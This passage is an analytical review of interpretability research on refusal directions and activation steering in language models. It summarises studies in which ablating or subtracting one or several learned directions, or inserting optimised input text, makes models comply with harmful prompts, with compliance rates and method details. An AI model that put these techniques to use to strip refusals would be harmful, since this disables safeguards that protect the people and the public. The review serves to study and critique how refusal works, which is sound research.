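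Subtracting a direction perpendicular to the standard refusal direction can also switch off refusal, at least on Llama. "Refusal is mediated by a single direction" is easy to read as ruling this out, and Lim and colleagues came closest to testing that reading. They took their abstention direction, removed the part that lay along the safety-refusal direction, and subtracted what was left. Llama then answered 87% of the harmful prompts, compared with 88% when they subtracted the whole abstention direction. On Qwen and Gemma, the effect became much weaker but did not vanish.

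Subtracting this second direction does not show that the model normally relies on it, because a large enough shift might disrupt the computation that leads to refusal even if that computation never uses the direction. The control, a single random vector per model, makes such general disruption less likely, but ablating the perpendicular direction would test more directly whether refusal depends on it. Either way, the claim that only one direction can control refusal fails, though the experiments leave largely open which directions the model uses.

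The broader claim, that one direction controls refusal whatever the reason for it, has the least support. Ablating a safety direction left many refusals of impossible requests in place on Gemma and barely affected models instructed to refuse. Addition makes refusal look more unified, because adding almost any related direction strongly enough has the same effect. None of the later experiments that report model sizes used a model larger than 12 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the different kinds of refusal separate further or merge in models as large as the biggest that Arditi and colleagues studied.

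## Searching for further refusal directions by optimisation

While studying abstention, Lim and colleagues came across a second direction that can switch off refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more. They report several refusal directions that barely affect one another, and regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Because they found these by optimisation instead of averaging, it is unclear whether the directions show how a model refuses or only how an outsider can change whether it does.

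### One average, one direction

Subtracting one average from another gives one vector, whatever the examples look like. Suppose half of the harmful requests have the activation (4, 0), the other half have (0, 4), and every harmless request has (0, 0). The model might be using a separate signal for each half. But the harmful average is (2, 2), so the difference in means points along the diagonal, where none of the harmful requests lie.

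Arditi and colleagues repeated the calculation at every layer and token position, but this still gives only one vector for each combination, and most of these vectors may be useless. In Qwen2.5-7B, Wollschläger and colleagues found only one candidate difference in means that both caused refusal when added and had acceptably small side effects when ablated.

With gradient descent, the researcher specifies the behaviour a direction should produce instead of deriving the direction from two sets of examples. The search starts with a random direction, measures how far the model's behaviour is from the target, and repeatedly adjusts the direction to reduce the gap. Different starting points can lead to different directions, and the researcher can exclude directions found in earlier searches.

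Wollschläger and colleagues required two properties of a refusal direction. The first, monotonic scaling, is that adding more of the direction makes the model more likely to refuse. The second, surgical ablation, is that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its replies to harmless ones. The search penalised directions that failed to cause refusal when added, failed to stop it when removed, or changed replies to harmless requests when removed. It added directions at only one strength, so monotonic scaling had to be checked afterwards.

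The experiments covered seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A judge model scored how far the replies complied with harmful requests. Ablating the difference-in-means direction and ablating the optimised direction both gave an average score of 72% across the seven models. The optimised directions did better when subtracted, averaging 70% against 66%, and ablating them reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by less. The search found no stronger direction for ablation than averaging did, so its main advantage here is that it can be run again to look for different directions.

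### Concept cones

To look for many directions at once, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N. The concept cone that these vectors generate is the set

C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, and at least one λᵢ > 0}

and every direction in C must have both refusal properties. With N = 1, the cone is a single ray. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), it is a quarter of the plane, which includes (2, 1) but not (1, −1). The weights cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another might cancel their effects. A cone is therefore much smaller than the subspace around it. In five dimensions, it fills only 1/32 of that subspace.

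Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but the worst directions became much less effective as the dimension grew. On Gemma-2-2B, the decline at five dimensions was so marked that they suggest the model does not support a cone of that size, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about all seven models. By their definition, a single failing direction disqualifies a cone, yet they set no minimum score for the sampled directions. When no set of basis vectors passed their selection test, they kept the set whose samples worked best. The figure of five dimensions therefore depends on a judgement about when the decline becomes too steep, and a stricter reader could choose a smaller number.

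Wollschläger and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen2.5. The worst directions deteriorated faster in the smaller models, which they tentatively attribute to the width of the residual stream (1,536 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest). A wider stream could allow more perpendicular directions that affect refusal. But larger models differ in more than width, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

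Causing refusal was easier than stopping it, and nearly all directions sampled from the Qwen2.5 cones still caused refusal when added, even when the cones had many dimensions. Like Joad and colleagues' eleven directions, this result is compatible with a single underlying direction. Here that direction would be s = (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N, which runs through the middle of the cone. Every unit vector in the cone has a cosine of at least 1/√N with s, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.45 in five. The basis vectors, at the edges of the cone, overlap with s least, and Wollschläger and colleagues observed that they tend to deteriorate first.

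The ablation results, which weaken as the cone's dimension grows, are harder to explain this way. If an activation lies along s, ablating an edge direction of a five-dimensional cone removes only a fifth of the signal. That could stop refusal if the signal is normally only just strong enough to cause it. Otherwise, the edge directions must be affecting something besides s.

A further test on Gemma-2-2B suggests that the directions are not just copies of one another. Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from the model's four-dimensional cone and kept the best result for each prompt. For comparison, they ablated a single optimised direction and randomly sampled the same number of replies. The cone did better with few attempts, so some prompts seem to respond more to one direction than to another. The advantage disappeared with many attempts.

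### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one does not immediately change the activation's component along the other. But later layers can make the second component depend on the first. Suppose an activation has perpendicular components x and y, and a later layer adds max(0, x + y − 1) to y. With x = y = 1, the layer adds 1, so y becomes 2. If a researcher first ablates x, setting it to 0, the layer adds max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and y stays at 1, half its final value without the ablation.

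Wollschläger and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in Gemma-2-2B. They optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. When ablating either of two perpendicular directions stops refusal, part of the effect may therefore come from weakening the other.

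They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x_l be the ordinary activation at layer l, and let x_l(without v) be the activation there when the researcher ablates v at that layer and every earlier one. Directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(x_l, u) = cos(x_l(without v), u) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l(without u), v)

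The search enforced this approximately by penalising differences between the two sides over the first 90% of layers. Extending the penalty to later layers constrained the model's replies too much.

Because the definition uses cosine, a component can score higher even when its value falls. In the toy case, the final activation with x in place is (1, 2), whose cosine with the y-axis is 0.89. Removing x changes the activation to (0, 1), which halves the value of y but raises the cosine to 1, because the whole vector is shorter. The distortion should be much smaller in a real model, where an activation has thousands of numbers and one component is usually a small part of it. Still, cosine measures a component's share of the activation, so it can stay the same while the component's value changes.

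Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for a refusal direction that was independent of the difference in means, a second that was independent of both, and so on until they had five. Each suppressed refusal clearly better than a random vector, though later ones tended to work less well. On Gemma-2-2B, they also ablated the new directions together. Compliance with harmful requests rose with each direction they added, and with four or more it exceeded the compliance from ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement. They concluded that refusal involves multiple independent mechanisms.

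### Several inputs to one mechanism

The joint ablation is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose an activation contains three numbers, x, y and z, which all equal 1 and do not affect one another, and the last layers compute the strength of refusal as max(0, x + y + z − 1). The strength is 2 with all three numbers present, 1 after any one is removed, and 0 after any two are removed. Removing several directions works better than removing one, even though a single sum determines whether the model refuses. Independent directions may therefore be separate inputs to one mechanism, and a condition that skips the last tenth of the layers would not detect that they are combined there.

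The way Wollschläger and colleagues trained the directions makes a shared mechanism more likely. They acknowledge that they optimised every direction on the same target outputs, which may limit how distinct the directions can be. The model had produced those outputs with the difference-in-means direction added or ablated, so the search rewarded each new direction for reproducing that direction's effects. Directions trained towards different kinds of refusal and compliance would be a better test.

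Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide direct evidence that dissimilar directions can work through the same parts of a model. They compared a difference in means with two learned refusal vectors on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors' pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced which connections between the model's components carried its effect. On average, about a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect of the difference in means, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Connections identified with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, whereas random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

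Some overlap is unavoidable, since all three vectors make the model produce similar words. Cheng and colleagues also applied them at the same layer and did not test directions optimised to be independent. Their result shows that a low cosine is no evidence for several mechanisms, but it doesn't refute the claim that several exist.

Even components with separate effects can be hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates a component that produces safety warnings from one that produces deflections about the model itself. The effects are most distinct at layer 20. This could mean that the model has two independent refusal circuits, or that it has two upstream classifiers with a common later stage. At layer 31, ablating the safety component also affects refusals of self-referential prompts. This is consistent with a common stage near the output,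 although the confidence interval for the effect, 0.05 to 1.35, only just excludes zero.

### Little follows from a small cosine

The cosine between two random directions in a d-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is about 0.017 for d = 3,584. Finding that two directions are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence of how a model uses them, because almost any two unrelated directions would be.

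In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) trained a method that rotates a model's 3,584-dimensional activations, and its solutions ended up far from the usual refusal direction. In the introduction, they take this as a sign that safety-relevant structure extends "well beyond the refusal direction". Later, they say that this stronger claim does not follow, and describe the result as evidence of sufficiency rather than necessity. To show that one direction is insufficient, they would have to constrain the rotation towards the refusal direction and measure how much control they lost, which they have not done.

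This objection applies less to Wollschläger and colleagues, because they required the directions to be perpendicular in advance and then tested the directions' effects. But the constraint is weak, since excluding one direction from a 3,584-dimensional space leaves 3,583 dimensions to search. The search could therefore find a vector that changes refusal but doesn't correspond to a unit in the model's computation.

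Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, also give a mathematical reason why many vectors steer alike. If some part of the activation has no effect on later layers, adding that part to a steering vector doesn't change the output. For instance, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 5) has the same effect, though the vectors' cosine is only 0.20. In such cases, behaviour alone cannot show which vector represents the concept. Their proof treats the later layers as approximately linear, and their experiments concern traits such as politeness and truthfulness, not refusal.

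The experiments are also less conclusive than the argument. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one barely changed how classifiers scored the models' replies. But when Venkatesh and Kurapath used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the raw scores for the next token changed a great deal. On Qwen2.5-3B, the change was about as large as the effect of steering. Vectors with similar effects on the trait therefore differed considerably in their other effects.

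Ablating two vectors' directions can have different effects even when the vectors are equivalent under this argument. For example, if the activation is (1, 0), ablating the direction of (1, 0) removes the first number completely, while ablating the direction of (1, 5) leaves 96% of it.

### Changing refusal through an unused route

An ablation can also succeed through a part of the activation that the model does not normally use for the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem for activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one input into its run on another. A direction can have two components, one that differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, and one that affects the output but normally stays constant. Copying along this direction changes the output, so the model appears to store the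 relevant information there.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a two-number example to show that copying part of an activation change can affect the output even when copying the whole change does not. In the example, switching inputs changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output equals the second number. Copying the whole change therefore leaves the output the same. But the part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), so copying only that part raises the output by 0.5.

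Directional ablation uses the same projection. If the activation is (1, 0), ablating the diagonal subtracts (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5). If lowering the second number makes later layers less likely to produce a refusal, the ablation weakens refusal even though that number carried no information about the request.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training that rewards larger effects tends to select such combinations. In one example, patching along a learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer to a movie-review prompt three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. They did not study refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues did penalise side effects on harmless requests, but that penalty does not prevent the search from using an otherwise unused route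 on harmful ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues tried to show that input text can move a model's activations along their directions. An automated search found text that greatly reduced the activation along the first independent direction, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful prompts, about as often as when they ablated the direction. This shows that unusual text can move activations along the direction. But the search also rewarded compliance directly, so the compliance may not be due to the direction. The experiment also doesn't show that the direction matters when the model refuses an ordinary request.

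### Faster estimates of a refusal subspace

Searching for cones requires running the model and calculating gradients many times. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, replaces this search with a calculation on stored activations. The method fits a non-linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests, then takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. It took seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search. Because it does not select directions for their effect on refusal, it is also less likely to find ones that change refusal through a route the model does not normally use.

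Winninger ablated one, three or five directions in five Qwen models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Difference in means | Cone search: 1, 3, 5 directions | Winninger's method: 1, 3, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 67%, 72%, 72% | 77%, 75%, 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 76%, 78%, 79% | 73%, 72%, 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52%, 56%, 56% | 52%, 83%, 92% |
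| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 23%, 28%, 34% | 20%, 62%, 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | not tested | 6%, 17%, 19% |

Ablating random directions left refusal unchanged on the 8B and 14B models, so the improvements there don't come just from removing more of the activation. But on the 1.7B model, random ablation raised compliance from 22% to 45%. The scores also have some measurement error, since the two judge models agreed on only 84% of replies.

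Winninger concludes that one direction is insufficient for larger models, but size alone can't explain the results. Ablating one direction in Qwen3-8B gave Winninger only 7%, while Cheng and colleagues reached 83% on the same model by subtracting a difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues reached 76% by ablating one direction in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Cheng and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which Winninger left on, and the studies also differed in prompts, judges and interventions. Reasoning might give a model more opportunities to return to refusal after an intervention, but nobody has isolated this effect from the other differences.

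The table also shows how much the apparent dimension depends on the method. On Qwen3-4B, the cone search gained almost nothing after the first direction, while Winninger's method rose from 52% to 92%. A simpler method, which computes a separate difference in means for each topic, reached 91% with five directions on the same model but only 37% on Qwen3-8B.

Wollschläger and colleagues' definition also requires that adding a direction cause refusal, and most of Winninger's later directions fail this test. On Qwen3-8B, adding the first direction caused refusal. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth had none at all. Ablation that left out the first direction was also much less effective. Removing the subspace formed by these directions weakens refusal, but the directions do not generate a concept cone.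 In the Qwen2.5 cones, by contrast, adding nearly every direction caused refusal, but ablating some of them did not stop it.

The two methods may therefore be finding different things. Winninger's classifier learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so its later directions could represent kinds of harm, or other differences between the prompts, that affect refusal only indirectly. Removing five directions from Qwen3-14B also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which Winninger could not explain. Winninger says it is unclear what the subspace represents or how it relates to subspaces found by other methods, and leaves the comparison to future work.

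## Controlled tests of whether steering does what its direction predicts

The refusal experiments mostly reported the share of prompts on which the model's behaviour changed. A rise from 20% to 70% does not show whether the intervention also had the opposite effect on some prompts. If a direction represents a behaviour, adding it should strengthen that behaviour on nearly every input, even if it also affects other behaviours. A direction that detects the behaviour well should also work well for steering. Both predictions have often failed when tested.

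### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined steering's effect on individual inputs instead of its average effect. They used contrastive activation addition, a common way of steering with a difference in means. Its training data are multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour. A question about short-sightedness, for example, might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and recorded the activation at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations.

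To measure the effect of steering, Tan and colleagues took the model's score for the answer letter showing the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other letter. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. If the difference in scores is −1 without steering and 1 at a strength of 1, the slope between those points is 2. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

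Tan et al. (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. For each input, they measured how steeply the model's preference for the target behavior rose or fell as steering strength increased. These slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the target behavior. Some datasets had two clusters of slopes, one of them negative, so the average slope described neither cluster.

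Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had used each letter equally often for the answer showing the behaviour, so the vector could not simply encode "A" or "B". But the models were still easier to steer when that answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others.

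Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. There may have been too little data or the data may have been poor, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or one dataset may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. This suggests that the cause lies more in the dataset than in the model, but it doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because both models received the same questions.

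Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors extracted without these instructions usually still worked when they were present, though less well on average. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This limitation matters because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

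### Which vectors work

Braun used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 similar datasets to study why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun built each steering vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others. For about a third of the test inputs, steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences that were averaged to make it. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. The second property is separability, which is how far apart the two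 groups of activations lie along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Vector length may explain some of the link between agreement and effect size. In the example, all four differences have the same length, but the first steering vector is three times as long as the second because its differences cancel out less. Braun added the vectors at their full length, so datasets with low agreement may have received a smaller push. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way is better evidence because it depends on the sign of each change, not its size.

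Braun considers several reasons why steering might fail:

- The added vector may push activations outside the range that later layers encountered in training.
- The vector may be entangled with other features and change those too.
- A fixed shift may be too simple to turn every activation without the behaviour into one with it.
- The right strength may vary between inputs, so that one setting is too weak for some and damages the output on others.

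Braun favours the third explanation because the directions of the differences varied much more in datasets that were hard to steer, while the relative spread of their lengths was similar in all datasets. That similarity is only weak evidence against the fourth explanation, because the distance between two training activations may differ from how far a new input's activation must move to change the model's answer. Braun also did not directly test whether steering pushed activations out of range.

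Better training prompts did not seem to help. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no prompt type clearly outperformed the others, and datasets that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard to steer with the rest. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, conclude that vectors are unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Braun goes further in the thesis, concluding that better training data cannot solve the problem.

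The results for individual inputs fit that stronger conclusion less well. The effects of different vectors on the same inputs were correlated much less consistently than their averages across datasets, and some correlations were negative, so different vectors often failed on different inputs. If the model's representation of the behaviour alone determined on which inputs steering fails, the vectors should have failed on the same ones. All seven prompt types also used the same questions, so the comparison could not show whether better questions would have helped.

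Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets, including some on truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the difference in means)² / (total variance within the two groups)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability overall, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Controlling for differences between datasets left the correlation at 0.74, so the ratio also helps to choose between layers for the same behaviour. Researchers can compute it before steering. Like Braun's effect sizes, though, it may partly reflect the length of the vector.

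To investigate why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known direction plus interfering features. The ratio tracked how well the difference in means recovered the known direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and depended much less on how many other features were active. Steering may therefore sometimes fail because researchers estimated the direction badly, even though a good one exists. But the artificial data contained a true direction by design, so the experiment cannot show that every real behaviour has one.

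### Accurate detectors that steer backwards

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many directions that detect a concept well but steer the model the opposite way from what their readings suggest. This conflicts with the view that separability predicts steering success, which implies that the directions that detect a concept best should be the safest to steer with.

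Torop and colleagues steered the outputs of attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head produces a short vector that the layer converts and adds to the residual stream. For every head, they calculated the difference between its mean outputs on examples with and without a concept, then added α times that difference to the head's output.

A vector is inverted, by their definition, if it meets three conditions. It must detect the concept well, with an AUROC above a threshold that was usually 0.85. It must have a large effect in the wrong direction, which they measure as

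inverted effect = (highest average concept score when α ≤ 0) − (lowest average concept score when α ≥ 0)

For example, if the score is 0.7 at α = −10, 0.5 at α = 0 and 0.2 at α = 10, the inverted effect is 0.5. This number cannot be negative because both ranges include α = 0. An erratic response could also produce a high value, so the third condition requires the concept score to fall fairly steadily as α rises. The analysis excluded steering strengths at which the model's output broke down.

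Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring small immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they used one set of questions to select the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest ordinary ones, then measured them again on new questions. Many of the inverted vectors still had strong reversed effects. One of Qwen's heads detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often as α increased.

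An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, so reversing its sign makes it useful. This differs from the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found, where a vector that worked on average failed on some inputs.

A direction can be a good readout and a bad lever if the head passes its reading to a part of the model that counteracts the concept:

```
concept in the text --> main route -----------> behaviour rises by 3
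concept in the text --> head reading rises by 1 --> behaviour falls by 1
```

When the concept is present, both routes operate and the behaviour rises by 2, so the head's reading predicts the behaviour perfectly. But if a researcher raises only the reading, the behaviour falls. Similarly, sweating is a reliable sign that someone is hot, but it cools them down. Torop and colleagues have not shown that inverted heads work this way, and they leave the mechanism open.

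For each later head that detects the concept, they measured how far steering moved the head's output along its own concept direction, relative to how much this reading normally varies. Ordinary vectors tended to raise the readings, as if the concept were present, and inverted vectors tended to lower them. The effect was already present at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so it was not a reaction to the model's reply.

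Torop and colleagues average these shifts across later heads to get a "spoof score". The score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82% of the vectors correctly. They treat it as a diagnostic, not as an explanation of why the vectors differ.

They also counted how often strong inversions occur in Gemma, both in attention heads and in the outputs of whole layers. This count covered only vectors that detect the concept well and have a nearly steady effect:

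| Site in Gemma 3 12B | Vectors tested | Inverted / ordinary, effect of at least 0.1 | Effect of at least 0.3 | Effect of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 / 95 | 42 / 52 | 21 / 32 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 / 13 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 8 |

Among heads with strong effects, inverted vectors were almost as common as ordinary ones, so accurate detection did not reliably show which sign to use. Inversion was much less of a problem for layer outputs, where no inverted effect exceeded 0.25. The usual refusal vectors and those in Braun's study act on the residual stream, so these results give little reason to suspect that their signs are wrong. However, Torop and colleagues made this comparison on only one model.

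Inversions matter most for inference-time intervention, which picks the heads that detect a concept best and steers them all with the same sign, so any inverted heads work against the others. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign of each head with a negative spoof score, then tried both promoting and suppressing each of the five concepts in the three models. The correction improved on the original method in 27 of these 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The largest improvement was for corrigibility in Gemma, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

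These percentages compare the correction with uncorrected steering, which could itself be ineffective. When the goal was to suppress truthfulness in Qwen, uncorrected steering raised the average score from 0.83 to 0.85. The correction brought it back to 0.83, which is an improvement but no better than leaving the model alone. When the goal was to promote truthfulness in Qwen, the correction lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.86.

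### Successful steering can also mislead

A direction can also steer well without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task it would otherwise have to infer from examples in the prompt. Some steered with more than 90% accuracy, but converting them into scores for words in the vocabulary produced an incoherent mixture. Non-linear probes could decode five of ten such vectors, but none of the decoders tried worked on the other five.

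Steering may produce the intended answers even when it has little to do with the intended concept. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace in three models that could turn wrong judgements about arithmetic into right ones. The subspace apparently tracked the answer the model was about to give, right or wrong, rather than arithmetic truth. On new examples, a probe for the correct answer performed at chance, while a probe for the model's own prediction was perfect.

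The same problem affects attempts to repair faulty reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested such interventions on rules that the models already handled well, and found that the interventions often just pushed the models towards one label. This looks like better reasoning on a test where that label is correct. The bias towards particular answer letters that Tan and colleagues observed could mislead researchers in a similar way.

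### Do steering vectors contain the expected features?

Sparse autoencoders are another way to check what a steering vector represents. If adding a vector makes a model write about baseball, we might expect the vector to contain the autoencoder's baseball feature. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, presented at ICML 2026) tested this on 950 concepts from two benchmarks, one of them *AxBench* (2025). It covered four methods of building steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model.

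For each vector, Shukla checked whether the matching feature was among the top 20 in the autoencoder's decomposition. The feature appeared there at most 0.4% of the time, or for about four of the 950 concepts. Drawing 20 features at random from an autoencoder with 16,384 would include the right one about 0.12% of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated directly from activations mostly matched features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the expected features.

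The problem may lie with the autoencoder rather than the vectors. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found two problems with using an autoencoder to decompose steering vectors from the same model. An autoencoder adds a fixed number to each feature's score before the test for whether the feature is active. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so these fixed numbers can dominate the result. When Mayne and colleagues decomposed a vector for corrigibility, four of its five strongest features were also among the top five for an all-zero vector. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because it was made by subtracting one average activation from another, which removes components that all ordinary activations share and that the autoencoder was trained on.

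The second problem is that an autoencoder can't assign negative amounts of a feature. A steering vector may work partly by reducing features associated with the opposite behaviour. Of the features active on Mayne and colleagues' training prompts, 51% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The autoencoder gives these a value of zero and may instead activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way.

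The labels may be wrong as well. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is active, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that these texts are a poor guide to which features steer well, and that a feature's influence on the output is a better one. The gap between detection and control therefore also exists within the autoencoder. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the features that strongly influenced the output. On the AxBench benchmark, steering with these features worked almost as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, although prompting still worked better. If the labels in Shukla's test were poor, Shukla may have searched good vectors for the wrong features.

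These objections don't fully explain the results for the vectors trained by gradient descent. Calculating a cosine doesn't require running the vector through the autoencoder, so the fixed numbers can't be why the two directions are nearly perpendicular. But very different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, as the searches for refusal directions showed. Cheng and colleagues add that refusal vectors work mainly by changing what attention heads write to the residual stream, and hardly at all by changing which tokens the heads attend to. They found recognisable concepts in what the steered heads wrote, even when they found none in the vector itself. The expected feature may therefore not appear until later layers have processed the vector.

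A forum post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, reports a more encouraging result with a different decomposition method. It found several abstract refusal features in a steering vector for Phi-3 Mini and could steer the model with combinations of them. However, *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* reports that three models responded much more strongly to differences in means than to autoencoder features, which needed much larger pushes. This makes it hard to treat autoencoder features as the standard for judging steering vectors. *AxBench* acknowledges that there is no definitive list of a model's features to check either against.

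Shukla's result is strong evidence against inferring that a vector contains a concept's labelled feature just because it steers towards that concept. It doesn't show whether the problem is the vector, the autoencoder or the label. A useful control would be to run ordinary texts about the same 950 concepts through the autoencoder. If the expected features rarely reached the top 20 there either, the vectors would not be the main problem. Mayne and colleagues suggest separately decomposing the activations with and without the behaviour, then subtracting the results. This gives the autoencoder only ordinary activations and allows the difference to include negative amounts of a feature.

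### Repairing a vector without abandoning linearity

Many of these failures have remedies that still add a fixed vector to the activations, such as reversing the sign of inverted heads or choosing better training examples. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) took the second approach for refusal in *Genesis Steering*. They built vectors from seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 helpful replies for each vector, and tested them on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their score is the share of prompts on which a vector could switch the model from refusing to complying, averaged with the share on which it could do the reverse.

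On Tülu, the best dataset scored 0.990 and the worst 0.730. The vectors were calculated the same way, so the difference came from the examples. Bodin and colleagues may have seen a larger benefit than Braun because they changed the examples themselves, whereas Braun varied the prompts around a fixed set of questions.

Bodin and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that a model's own fine-tuning data give the strongest refusal vectors. The best dataset came from Tülu's fine-tuning data, but an outside dataset scored 0.977 and beat the other two that Tülu had been trained on. The datasets also ranked in almost the same order on Llama, which is not known to have been trained on any of them. Some datasets clearly produce better refusal vectors than others, but the reason may not be that the model was trained on them.

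The choice of tokens and layers also affects whether steering works. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to where the researchers extracted the vector. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all their datasets, so some of the behaviours they couldn't steer might have responded at another layer.

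Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal vector by trying several on a separate validation set and keeping the one that worked best. This is sensible if the aim is to control a model. But if researchers choose the sign, layer and strength by watching the behaviour, successful steering is no longer evidence that a direction that detects a property well also controls the related behaviour well.

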